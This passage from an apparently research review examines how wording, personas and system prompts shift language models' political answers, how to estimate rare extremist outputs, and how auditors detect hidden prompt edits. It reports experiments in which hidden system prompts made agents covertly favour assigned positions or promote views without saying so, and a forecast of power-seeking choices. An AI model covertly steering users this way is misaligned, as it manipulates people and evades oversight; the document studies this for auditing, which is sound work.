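The small models were less predictable. Three of the four moved to the right on economics when given the label "left-libertarian", Qwen2.5 7B by 2.83 points. This may be because Americans often use "libertarian" for people who want free markets. On the social axis, the label moved Mistral 7B less (1.25 points) than rephrasing did (1.51).

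Debevc and colleagues used ten wordings for each persona, five short and five long, so their results depend less on any one wording. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. But the models could not play every role. As authoritarian leftists, all but the smallest gave left-wing answers on about three quarters of the economic statements, yet gave authoritarian answers on only 48% of the social ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. In this role, one model cited socialist equality when it rejected a claim of racial superiority.

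These personas were all part of the text that accompanied the question. Results conflict for instructions placed in the system prompt. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used five system prompt templates to tell models to answer from a "left" or a "right" position, then asked 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. Most models changed few answers. Replacing the label with positions on nine topics, including vaccine mandates and healthcare, barely increased the shift.

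Bianchi and colleagues then took the ideology out of the system prompt and put four example questions with slanted answers into the user's message. The assistant's answers shifted substantially, mainly on economics, and shifted more as the number of examples grew. They conclude that system prompts were largely ineffective and that user prompts worked.

The comparison does not support that conclusion about position, because the form of the text also changed. The system prompt described a viewpoint, whereas the user's message gave example answers to exactly the same kind of question. Examples may work better than descriptions in either position. A fair test would try the same examples in both.

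Bućan and colleagues also put their ideological personas in the system prompt, but found that the personas explained most of the variation in scores. The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement with *Political Plasticity*. Many of the models in that paper were small and old, and the newest, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, were among the few that shifted markedly in response to the system prompt.

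### The results side by side

The table lists the changes roughly from the bottom of the ladder to the top. "Compass points" are points on the 20-point axes of the Political Compass Test, and "stance points" are points on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Change | Side | Study | Models and versions | Shift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | User | *Political Ideology Shifts* | 7 models, 4 orders | 0.05–0.25 compass points in large models, up to 1.27 in small ones | Forced choice, older models |
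| Rephrased instruction | User | *Political Ideology Shifts* | 7 models, 4 phrasings | 0.11–0.62 compass points in large models, up to 1.51 in small ones | Phrasings set different tasks |
| Language | User | Debevc and colleagues | 8 models, 14 languages | Often 0.5–0.8 compass points | Translations may differ in meaning |
| Note to accept premises | User | Debevc and colleagues | 8 models, 1 wording | 0.59–3.12 compass points (social axis) | Raises agreement in general |
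| Existing or new policy | User | ScholarPeer on Wynes and colleagues | 6 chatbots, 24 scenarios | 70% against 34% in favour | Describes two situations |
| Charged terms | User | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 10 models, 5 pairs per topic and country | 0.74 stance points | Terms differ in meaning |
| Slanted premises | User | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 10 models, 5 questions per side, topic and country | 1.14 stance points | Counts helpful answers as stance |
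| User's stated ideology | User | Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | 8 models, 2,700 user profiles | 0.61–1.48 stance points | Multiple choice only |
| "Right-authoritarian" persona | User | *Political Ideology Shifts* | 7 models, 1 label | 4.67–7.18 compass points in large models | One label, forced choice |
| "Left" or "right" role | System | Bianchi and colleagues | Mostly small models, 5 templates | Few changed answers in most models | Yes-or-no answers only |
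| Ideological personas | System | Bućan and colleagues | 7 models, 12 personas | 88% (economic) and 93% (social) of variation | Personas span the whole range |

Converting the shifts to percentages of the scale may be misleading. Charged terms would come to about 19% (0.74 of a possible 4 points) and the "right-authoritarian" label to between 23% and 36%, which would make a change of vocabulary seem almost as powerful as naming an ideology.

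The comparison is misleading because the scales work differently. The figure for charged terms is the distance between two versions that pull in opposite directions, while the figure for the label is the distance from an unlabelled persona. A compass score also combines answers to dozens of statements on very different subjects, so a model has to change many answers to move far. The sizes can be compared reliably only within a study, where large models' answers clearly shift least with format, somewhat more with paraphrase and most with a named ideology.

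### The case that models are fragile

Models' political answers can be fragile even if option order hardly affects them, because cues nobody meant as instructions move the answers in a predictable political direction. In the experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, all 40 comparisons of terminology and premises, covering ten models and two answer formats, went in the expected direction. If the sensitivity were only noise, charged terms would have pushed some models left and others right. All but two of the comparisons remained statistically significant when the analysis allowed for answers on the same topic being related.

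Two people who ask the same question in their own vocabulary can get different answers. In multiple choice, the openly available models took opposite sides in 24.0% of the matched pairs. Newer models do not always do better, since GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9%. The other two commercial models did so in at most 0.9%, so such reversals are avoidable.

Using a larger model does not reliably prevent these shifts either. *Political Ideology Shifts* found that the advantage of large models disappeared when the instruction changed, and that large models often reacted more strongly to a named ideology. An operator might welcome this because it makes the assistant easier to steer. But the assistant may also respond more strongly to hints the operator never intended it to follow, such as a user's choice of words.

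### The case for an artefact of measurement

The opposing view is that much of the reported sensitivity comes from answer formats and scoring. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model which always picks the first option on the Political Compass Test, regardless of the statement, scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end under the standard order, more than most of the shifts in the table. When they combined the standard order with reversed ones, this score fell to zero.

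A score of zero does not prove that a model is moderate. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre under every persona, and its individual answers pointed in the requested direction exactly half of the time, so it was not responding to the politics of the statements. Studies that treat such models' scores as opinions will find plenty of instability, but readers can learn little from it about a capable assistant.

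Forcing one answer per question exaggerates small changes too. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and a rewording lowers it to 49%. A researcher who records only the likelier answer will report a changed answer, although the probability moved by only two percentage points. Debevc and colleagues found that making the models favor their likeliest answers more strongly made the answers less random but more dependent on the prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts* recorded only the likeliest answer, so its figures for rephrasing may be too high.

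The choice of measure also affects how large the shift appears in models that respond to instructions. In the system-side experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, the most probable answers of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2 2B shifted markedly, but the average probability of a "yes" changed much less.

In the original questions of *Political Plasticity*, "yes" was always the answer in favour of more freedom. When the researchers reversed the questions, most models shifted more strongly, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had been trained on similar questionnaires. A simpler explanation is that the slanted examples changed how likely the models were to say "yes", with less regard to the content of the question. When the final experiment mixed the two kinds of question, most models outside the GPT-5 family moved little, as one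 would expect if the shifts on each kind cancelled out.

Personas that cause large shifts on a questionnaire may also have little effect on other tasks. Debevc and colleagues had models judge whether texts were hate speech while using the same personas. Personas that moved the compass scores by several points typically shifted the average probability of a "hate" verdict by no more than 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a rather indirect test, though, because classifying texts doesn't involve expressing an opinion.

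### What survives open-ended answers

The obvious way to decide between the two readings is to ask for free-text answers, which removes the fixed options and the forced choice. Among the openly available models tested by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, reversals for charged terms fell from 24.0% of pairs in multiple choice to 9.8% in free text. Among the commercial models, they fell from 7.3% to 1.2%. The format therefore apparently accounts for more than half of the reversals. But a model that writes a balanced paragraph takes no side, so it cannot switch, and part of the fall may reflect lower engagement rather than a firmer stance.

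Results from free-text answers also depend on which model judges them. For the openly available models, the reversal rate, or how often models switched sides, ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across three judge models. The average shift depended much less on the judge, differing by 0.09 points on average from the result of all three combined. The direction of the effect is therefore well established, but any reversal rate needs to be reported with the judge used.

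Letting a model answer in its own words can change the position it expresses. Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen models with and without a reasoning phase before the answer. With reasoning, the scores varied less between prompts, especially on the social axis, but moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

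A test format can hide a model's leaning as well as create a false appearance of one. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), six models argued either side of 220 contested questions with almost equal force when asked to make a case. When a user asked for advice on the same questions, all six moved towards the side they had picked in a forced choice, though by very different amounts. A researcher who tested a system prompt only by requesting arguments could easily miss a shift in the advice users would get.

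Measurement artefacts explain much of the smallest shifts, which rest on forced choices. They explain much less of the effect of charged terms and slanted premises, which shift answers in both formats and across many questions. The effect of a user's stated ideology is probably not just an artefact either. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested it only in multiple choice, but the assistants in Timoneda's audit also adapted to users' views in open conversation. For named ideologies, the direction of the shift is the same across ten wordings of each persona, except for the authoritarian left, but its exact size was measured only with a questionnaire.

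### The missing rungs on the system side

None of the experiments in the table made a minor edit to the system prompt of a deployed assistant. The two system-side studies assigned whole ideologies, which puts them on the top rung. The New York Times replay compared whole prompts and ran outside the product. The best available estimates for a single added line, like the one about political incorrectness, therefore come from experiments on sentences in users' messages.

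Those estimates may not carry over to system prompts. A line in the system prompt could have a stronger effect than the same words from a user, because it carries the operator's authority. It could also have a weaker effect in a commercial assistant, where it sits among pages of other rules, some of which may contradict it. *Political Plasticity* seems to find larger shifts from the user's side, but it compares descriptions with examples, not the same words in both places.

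An experimenter could start with the note on accepting premises, putting it in the user's message in one arm and in the system prompt in another. They could add five paraphrases and a placebo to each arm and score free answers to the same questions. If the shift of up to three points on the social axis also appeared with the note in the system prompt, it would be hard to attribute to one user's phrasing.

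## Estimating how often extremist answers occur

Because extremist answers are rare, a prompt edit can make them ten times as common without visibly moving an assistant's average stance. Suppose extremist answers score +2 on a scale from −2 to +2, and the rest average 0. If an edit raises the frequency of extremist answers from 1 to 10 in 100,000, the average moves by 0.00018 points. With 1,000 runs per arm and a standard deviation of one point between runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms' averages would be about 250 times as large as that change.

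In a product that answers ten million requests a day, the same edit raises the number of extremist answers from 100 to 1,000 a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million answer occurs about 2,500 times a day.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used a judge model to label answers from real ChatGPT conversations. The judge model classed 0.1 in 100,000 answers as extremist for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's existing test, a fixed set of prompts that had provoked bad answers before, gave 0.0% for all three models, so it did not detect the rise or the fall.

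The paper reports a 17.9-fold rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but this figure is uncertain because it rests on very few GPT-5 answers. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 in 100,000 would amount to one or two answers even if all 1.3 million conversations in the study had come from that model. The figures also compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of a system prompt edit.

### What a clean test rules out

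If each answer has a probability p of being extremist, the chance that n independent runs contain no extremist answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no extremist answers, which is about 3/n. If 1,000 runs produce none, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 3,000 extremist answers per million. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to calculate that a behaviour needs a rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 answers.

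The bound applies only to the questions in the test. If the 1,000 runs consist of 40 questions with 25 runs each, up to 7% of all questions could still get an extremist answer every time, even if the experimenter drew the 40 at random.

Comparing two prompts takes far more runs than a single clean test. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of runs per arm is approximately:

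n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the edit.

| Rate before | Rate after | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million |

With 235,000 runs per arm, the experimenter can expect about 24 extremist answers under the old prompt and 47 under the new one. Detecting a drop as large as the one from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would take about 1.5 million answers per model, which is more than Williams and colleagues had for all their models combined.

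The formula treats runs as independent, but in practice extremist answers tend to cluster in a few contexts. An experiment therefore needs more runs than the table lists.

### When most flagged answers are false alarms

Since nobody can read 235,000 answers per arm, a judge model has to classify most of them. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is extremist, and that the judge flags every extremist answer but also 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million answers, it would flag 100 extremist answers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged answers would be extremist.

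Comparing two arms does not solve this problem. If an edit doubles the true rate, the number of flagged answers rises from 1,100 to 1,200, an increase of only 9%. Detecting that increase takes about 1.8 million runs per arm, compared with 235,000 if there were no false alarms. An edit that only makes answers blunter could produce the same increase by raising the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 1,100.

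False alarms also add up when researchers send the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. A judge flagged Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer as harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but flagged at least one of 10,000 answers for 74.0%. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. Its true error rate was probably lower, because only 17.9% of requests ever got a flagged answer from Olmo 3, but some of the 74.0% may still be false alarms.

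The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of extremist answers that the judge catches. In the example, the formula gives (0.11% − 0.1%) / (100% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%, which is correct. But if the experimenter believes the false-positive rate is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the estimate doubles. To estimate that rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless answers.

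The correction is more useful for common behaviour, but the estimate can still be very uncertain. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian answers, a broader category than extremism. When models responded freely to questionnaire statements, an answer counted as authoritarian only if three judge models agreed. This rule identified 38% of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. After correction, the estimated share of authoritarian answers from EuroLLM was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 33.0% to 100%.

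Einwiller and colleagues had to train a separate judge with a much lower false-positive rate for realistic writing requests, where the rates were between about 1% and 8%. They also found that a system prompt telling the models to promote authoritarian views covertly greatly increased authoritarian answers in all but two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5. This is strong evidence that system prompts can steer models, but it reveals little about the effect of small edits.

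A judge that misses extremist answers makes them look rarer than they are. If it catches only one in five, the upper limit implied by 1,000 runs without a flag rises from 3,000 to 15,000 extremist answers per million. If the share it catches is unknown, those runs set no upper limit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that reported no defects, whose rate of zero could not be corrected to the true rate without independent human labels.

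Two-stage review handles false alarms much better than the formula does. The judge flags borderline answers too, and then people who don't know which arm an answer came from read everything it flagged. In the example, they read 1,100 answers instead of a million. They also read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many the judge missed.

Misses remain hard to estimate because the 3/n rule also applies to the sample of unflagged answers. If 10,000 unflagged answers contain nothing extremist, the judge could still be missing up to three in 10,000, three times the true rate in the example. For this reason, Nikolaev and Mattheis did not check the documents their models had discarded, and they present their figures for extremist training text as a lower bound. Reading more of the answers that the judge almost flagged would help. A lower bound may be enough to compare two prompts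 if the judge misses the same share of extremist answers under both.

### Sampling threads from real traffic

A few contexts can account for nearly all of an assistant's extremist answers, whereas most questions contribute a little to its average stance. Suppose 1% of requests come from hostile threads, where 1% of answers are extremist, and the rate everywhere else is one in 100,000. If an edit to the system prompt triples the rate in hostile threads and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate rises from 1.1 to 3.1 in 10,000. A test with only neutral questions would miss this increase, however many questions it included.

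Angell and colleagues found that context can matter even more than this. Harmless rewordings of the same request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A test therefore needs contexts that resemble the ones users create. A public collection of such contexts for Grok has existed since February 2026.

For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered 182,707 public threads containing 1,098,394 posts from March to early October 2025. They searched for Grok's replies in six-hour blocks and reconstructed the conversation above each one. They took up to 300 conversations per block in most months, but only about 150 in July and the first week of August. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people reviewed all of them. Most contained obscene language or insults, and in some Grok had copied the tone of a hostile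 user.

The software labelled no reply as an attack on a group's identity, even though Grok published antisemitic posts during this period. The zero is therefore better evidence about the collection and the software than about Grok. At 150 conversations per six hours, the collection would include only about 400 conversations from the 16 hours in July when the deprecated instructions were live. If none of them contained an extremist reply, the true share could still be as high as 0.75%.

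Some of the worst posts had probably also disappeared before collection, so Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a lower bound. The software gave each toxic reply only one label and checked for insults before identity attacks. It was designed to detect abusive language, so it could easily miss a politely worded extremist claim.

The threads are more useful as test material than as a record of how often Grok went wrong. An experimenter can cut each thread just before Grok's reply and have the model write a new reply in every arm. Williams and colleagues did this with private ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model would behave after release. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content later changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for the fixed set of difficult prompts. The predicted rates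 were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mostly because the test setup differed from the live product.

Outsiders can estimate these rates fairly closely with public data. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. But WildChat contains only conversations between one user and one assistant, not the arguments among several people in which Grok replies on X. The Grok collection includes these arguments, but the earlier Grok replies in a thread come from older prompts. Rerunning the last reply shows how a prompt edit changes that reply, but not how the whole conversation would have developed.

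Randomly sampling threads is an inefficient way to study rare answers. In the example where an edit triples the rate of extremist answers in hostile threads, detecting the change takes about 82,000 requests per arm in ordinary traffic, but about 770 per arm if only hostile threads are tested. The larger sample includes about 820 hostile threads, and the other 81,000 requests add almost no information about the change.

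The experimenter can therefore oversample hostile threads and correct for this by weighting each group by its share of real traffic. After the edit, the overall rate is 0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.001%, or about 0.031%. The experimenter has to sort the threads before seeing any answers, because otherwise a thread might count as hostile only because its answer was bad.

Ordinary requests still need a large sample of their own. If 10,000 of them produce no extremist answer, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary requests, which make up 99% of traffic, could produce as many extremist answers as the hostile threads do after the edit.

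The weights can also change quickly. If news of a scandal raises the share of hostile threads from 1% to 5%, the overall rate under the old prompt rises from 1.1 to 5.1 in 10,000, a bigger increase than the edit caused. Something similar may have happened on July 8, 2025, so it is better to report the rate for each kind of thread along with the weighted total.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

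Even with well-chosen threads, a test covers far fewer requests than a product receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the requests most likely to trigger an unwanted behaviour. They estimate the probability of that behaviour for each request, then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

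Suppose the highest probability among 100 requests is 0.1%, or 10⁻³, and among 1,000 requests it is 1%, or 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold, which gives 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, for 10,000 requests. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the sample. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

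Jones and colleagues also tested the method on system prompts. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and predicted how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The predictions were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned action more likely than the aligned one. The test used multiple-choice questions and whole prompts, so it doesn't show how well the method works for small edits.

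The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the sample and that the highest probabilities keep following the same curve. The first assumption fails when people set out to provoke the assistant. The second is hard to check, and a forecast based on ten values can change a lot with a different sample.

Other methods estimate a low rate directly with fewer runs. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered version of the model that gives bad answers more often. Each bad answer is weighted by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered version. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

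Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method starts many answers at once, pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome and drops some of the others. It then weights the answers so that the estimate stays correct on average. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.24 in 100,000, and one of the better versions of the method gave an average of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. However, single estimates typically varied by 2.0 in 100,000, more than the rate itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

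An advantage for research on extremism is that researchers can rescore the same answers under a different definition without biasing the estimate. Importance sampling can fail when the definition changes, because an altered model tuned to produce one kind of bad answer may rarely produce other kinds.

Both sampling methods need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on models with public weights. An operator could apply them, or the forecasting method, to the prompt before and after an edit. Forecasts that are often wrong by a factor of two or more cannot reliably detect a doubling in extremist answers, but they could reveal an edit that makes such answers a hundred times as common.

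## Detecting edits when the instructions are hidden

An operator can measure the effect of an edit by randomly assigning requests to the old or the new prompt. Outside auditors usually can't, because the operator decides which prompt each request gets and may not announce a change. They can only ask the same questions repeatedly and look for a date when the answers shift.

The system prompt is one of several things that can change between two dates. The operator may replace the model without changing its name, or send some requests to a different model (routing). Search results change with the news, and memory makes answers depend on the user's earlier conversations. Auditors can switch memory off and open a new chat for each question, but then they are testing an assistant that differs from the one many people use.

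Auditors have struggled to explain shifts in models' answers after the fact. Cen and colleagues, whose work Vasilyev summarises, queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and sudden changes, but could match only some of the sudden changes to known model updates.

### Comparing answers as vectors

Kröger and Barkett proposed an automatic alarm for such shifts in September 2025. They adapted a test that Levin and colleagues had developed to find out whether a service was using someone else's system prompt without permission. It requires only the assistant's answers:

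1. The auditor writes a fixed set of open questions. Kröger and Barkett used five per experiment, for example on how governments should address economic inequality.
2. The auditor collects several answers to each question in each of two periods.
3. A language model built for comparing texts turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The auditor averages the vectors for each period and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge.
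5. For each question, the auditor pools the answers from both periods, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the similarity. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random divisions with a similarity at least as low as the real one.

Kröger and Barkett simulated edits by adding text to short neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." In one experiment, the added text gave the model one of 20 religious worldviews, including Catholicism, atheism and Scientology. In another, the text made the model interested in or sympathetic to one of 20 controversies, such as Pizzagate or the flat Earth, and usually included an instruction to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions were about general politics and mentioned none of the controversies. A third experiment compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version rewritten to favour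 a conservative Christian worldview.

| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Controversies | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Controversies | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Controversies | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
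| Rewritten Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts. Much newer models have since replaced all four models tested, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any assistant that answers questions.

### What an alarm leaves open

Most of the edits were blunt, which makes the detection rate less impressive. The religious prompts openly named a worldview. The prompts about controversies come closer to covert steering, but even they added a full persona to a one-sentence prompt. The Grok result rests on a single altered version, which added one instruction and rewrote four others, all with openly conservative or religious language. xAI's edits of July 2025 named no ideology, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have caught them.

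Kröger and Barkett did not test any politically irrelevant edits. Their control comparisons used identical prompts, so the low false-alarm rate shows only that the test rarely reports a change when nobody has edited the prompt. The test might also have reported a change if someone had added a sentence about table formatting. They acknowledge that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt.

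The paper's list of controversies supports the same conclusion. It includes documented events such as Bridgegate, the closure of traffic lanes in New Jersey as political revenge. An interest in Bridgegate is hardly an ideology, but the test detected 185 of the 186 prompts in that experiment, so it presumably caught nearly all the prompts about such events.

An alarm also doesn't show the direction, size or cause of a change. The p-value doesn't measure size, because it tends to shrink as the auditor collects more answers. An assistant that starts using bullet points could trigger the alarm as easily as one that starts opposing abortion. Auditors therefore need a second step, in which blind judges score the stored answers from both periods for engagement and stance. Kröger and Barkett suggest a similar step, a comparison with the positions of political parties, but they consider existing evaluations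 too expensive to run frequently. The cost matters less if auditors score answers only after an alarm.

The test can also miss a rise in rare extremist answers, which hardly moves the average vector.

Auditors who test ten topics every day at the 5% level would get about 180 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem, but they simulated only one change and collected the second batch of answers straight away. The random divisions in step 5 are valid only if, without an edit, answers from different days are as alike as answers from the same day. Auditors would need to measure a live product's ordinary variation to know whether this holds.

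### Thirty days of answers

Vasilyev's 30-day study of Mistral, Gemini and Claude did this in September and October 2026. Five chatbot configurations answered two prompts twice a day, for a total of 600 runs. One prompt asked for scores from −5 to +5 for the 40 presidential actions, and the other asked about 15 hypothetical reforms.

For the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs on consecutive days, which listed the items in a different order. Over the following 24 days, it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Ordinary drift was small, but an auditor who reorders the items every day could mistake the effect of the order for an edit. Keeping the same order, or drawing a new random order for every run, avoids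 this.

Mistral was the exception because it moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service on September 27. Users would have noticed little more than a renamed private mode and, a day later, a missing option. But the average size of the scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.

The two unexplained episodes with Claude show why auditors should check both the wording and the judgements. On the six days when Sonnet 5 gave a later knowledge cutoff, its comments were about 16% longer but its scores for the presidential actions changed little, so a vector test might well have detected a change that hardly affected the political judgements. In the Opus 5 episode, the comments stayed the same length, but the share of actions scored zero rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at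 another.

Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, so no documented edit explains the episode. Vasilyev does not know what caused it.

Asking several companies' chatbots the same questions is a rough substitute for having a control group. Major news should affect more than one of them, so a sudden shift in only Mistral's answers suggests a change at Mistral. But this comparison can't distinguish an edited prompt from a new model. Vasilyev also used only one wording of each prompt and asked the chatbots for scores, so the figures may not apply to ordinary conversations about politics.

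### ChatGPT in 160 users' accounts

Vasilyev used temporary chats to keep earlier conversations out of the answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), measured how much those conversations affect ChatGPT's responses. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

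Two judge models, which were not shown the memory setting, then scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was only 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, larger than the difference between two answers without memory.

With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

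These preliminary results suggest that memory makes a small difference on average, much smaller than a stated ideology makes in experiments with invented users. The audit probably doesn't capture all personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and rough location even with memory off. Participants could also hide parts of answers before sharing them.

Memory also makes edits harder to detect. An assistant remembers more as a person uses an account, so its answers in that account can drift while the system prompt stays the same. Auditors can avoid this by using a new account, but then they can't detect an edit that changes how the assistant uses what it remembers.

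The Princeton researchers could run a controlled experiment from outside OpenAI because ChatGPT lets users turn memory on and off. Users have no such way to switch between last week's system prompt and this week's.

### Why users may not notice

Users see far more answers than auditors do, and they were the first to complain about Grok in 2025. But they are much less likely to notice a subtle lean, according to a randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked with the AI agent Claude Code to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it.

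The task included four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A hidden system prompt specified which option the agent should favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, with each option chosen by coin flip. The agent had to argue honestly and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When justifying their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that none of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent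 a position.

The lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, raising the chance that analysts chose the favoured option by an estimated 17 percentage points. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

Unsurprisingly, nobody noticed, since each analyst worked with only one version of the agent and had nothing to compare it with. Fact-checking would not have helped either, because the arguments were honest and both options were defensible. Users of a political assistant are in a similar position. In an example from Kröger and Barkett, a covertly Christian prompt leads a model to write about protecting "the most vulnerable" and making abortion rarer. A reader who hasn't seen the model's balanced answer under a neutral prompt could take this for the model's usual view.

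The trial probably overstates how easily people would overlook a political lean. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes the task as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and Lasser suspects that people are harder to influence when a bias conflicts with their own or the task matters more to them. A committed supporter of rent caps would probably notice an assistant arguing against them. But the agent had explicit orders to advocate one option, and many prompt edits contain no such orders. User complaints are therefore a reasonable way to find blunt edits, but their absence is weak evidence that nobody has edited the prompt.

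### Why operators keep prompts secret

Kröger and Barkett note that commercial system prompts are often proprietary. A good prompt can take a lot of testing to write, and a competitor can copy it in seconds. Levin and colleagues developed their test because operators worry about this. Operators can also argue that publishing detailed rules on forbidden subjects would help people get around them.

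These are good reasons to protect some parts of a prompt, but they hardly apply to its political instructions. An instruction to distrust the media has little value to a competitor and would not help anyone build a weapon. Both xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, so at least some companies can evidently bear the commercial cost. An operator that considers the cost too high could publish only the political passages, or show auditors the full text in confidence.

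An operator that keeps its entire system prompt secret could still publish the date of every edit. Auditors would then know which periods to compare and could run one test per edit instead of one per day. They would still need to know when the model or the search system changed, because they could not separate the effects of two changes made on the same day.

### Records, archives and operator experiments

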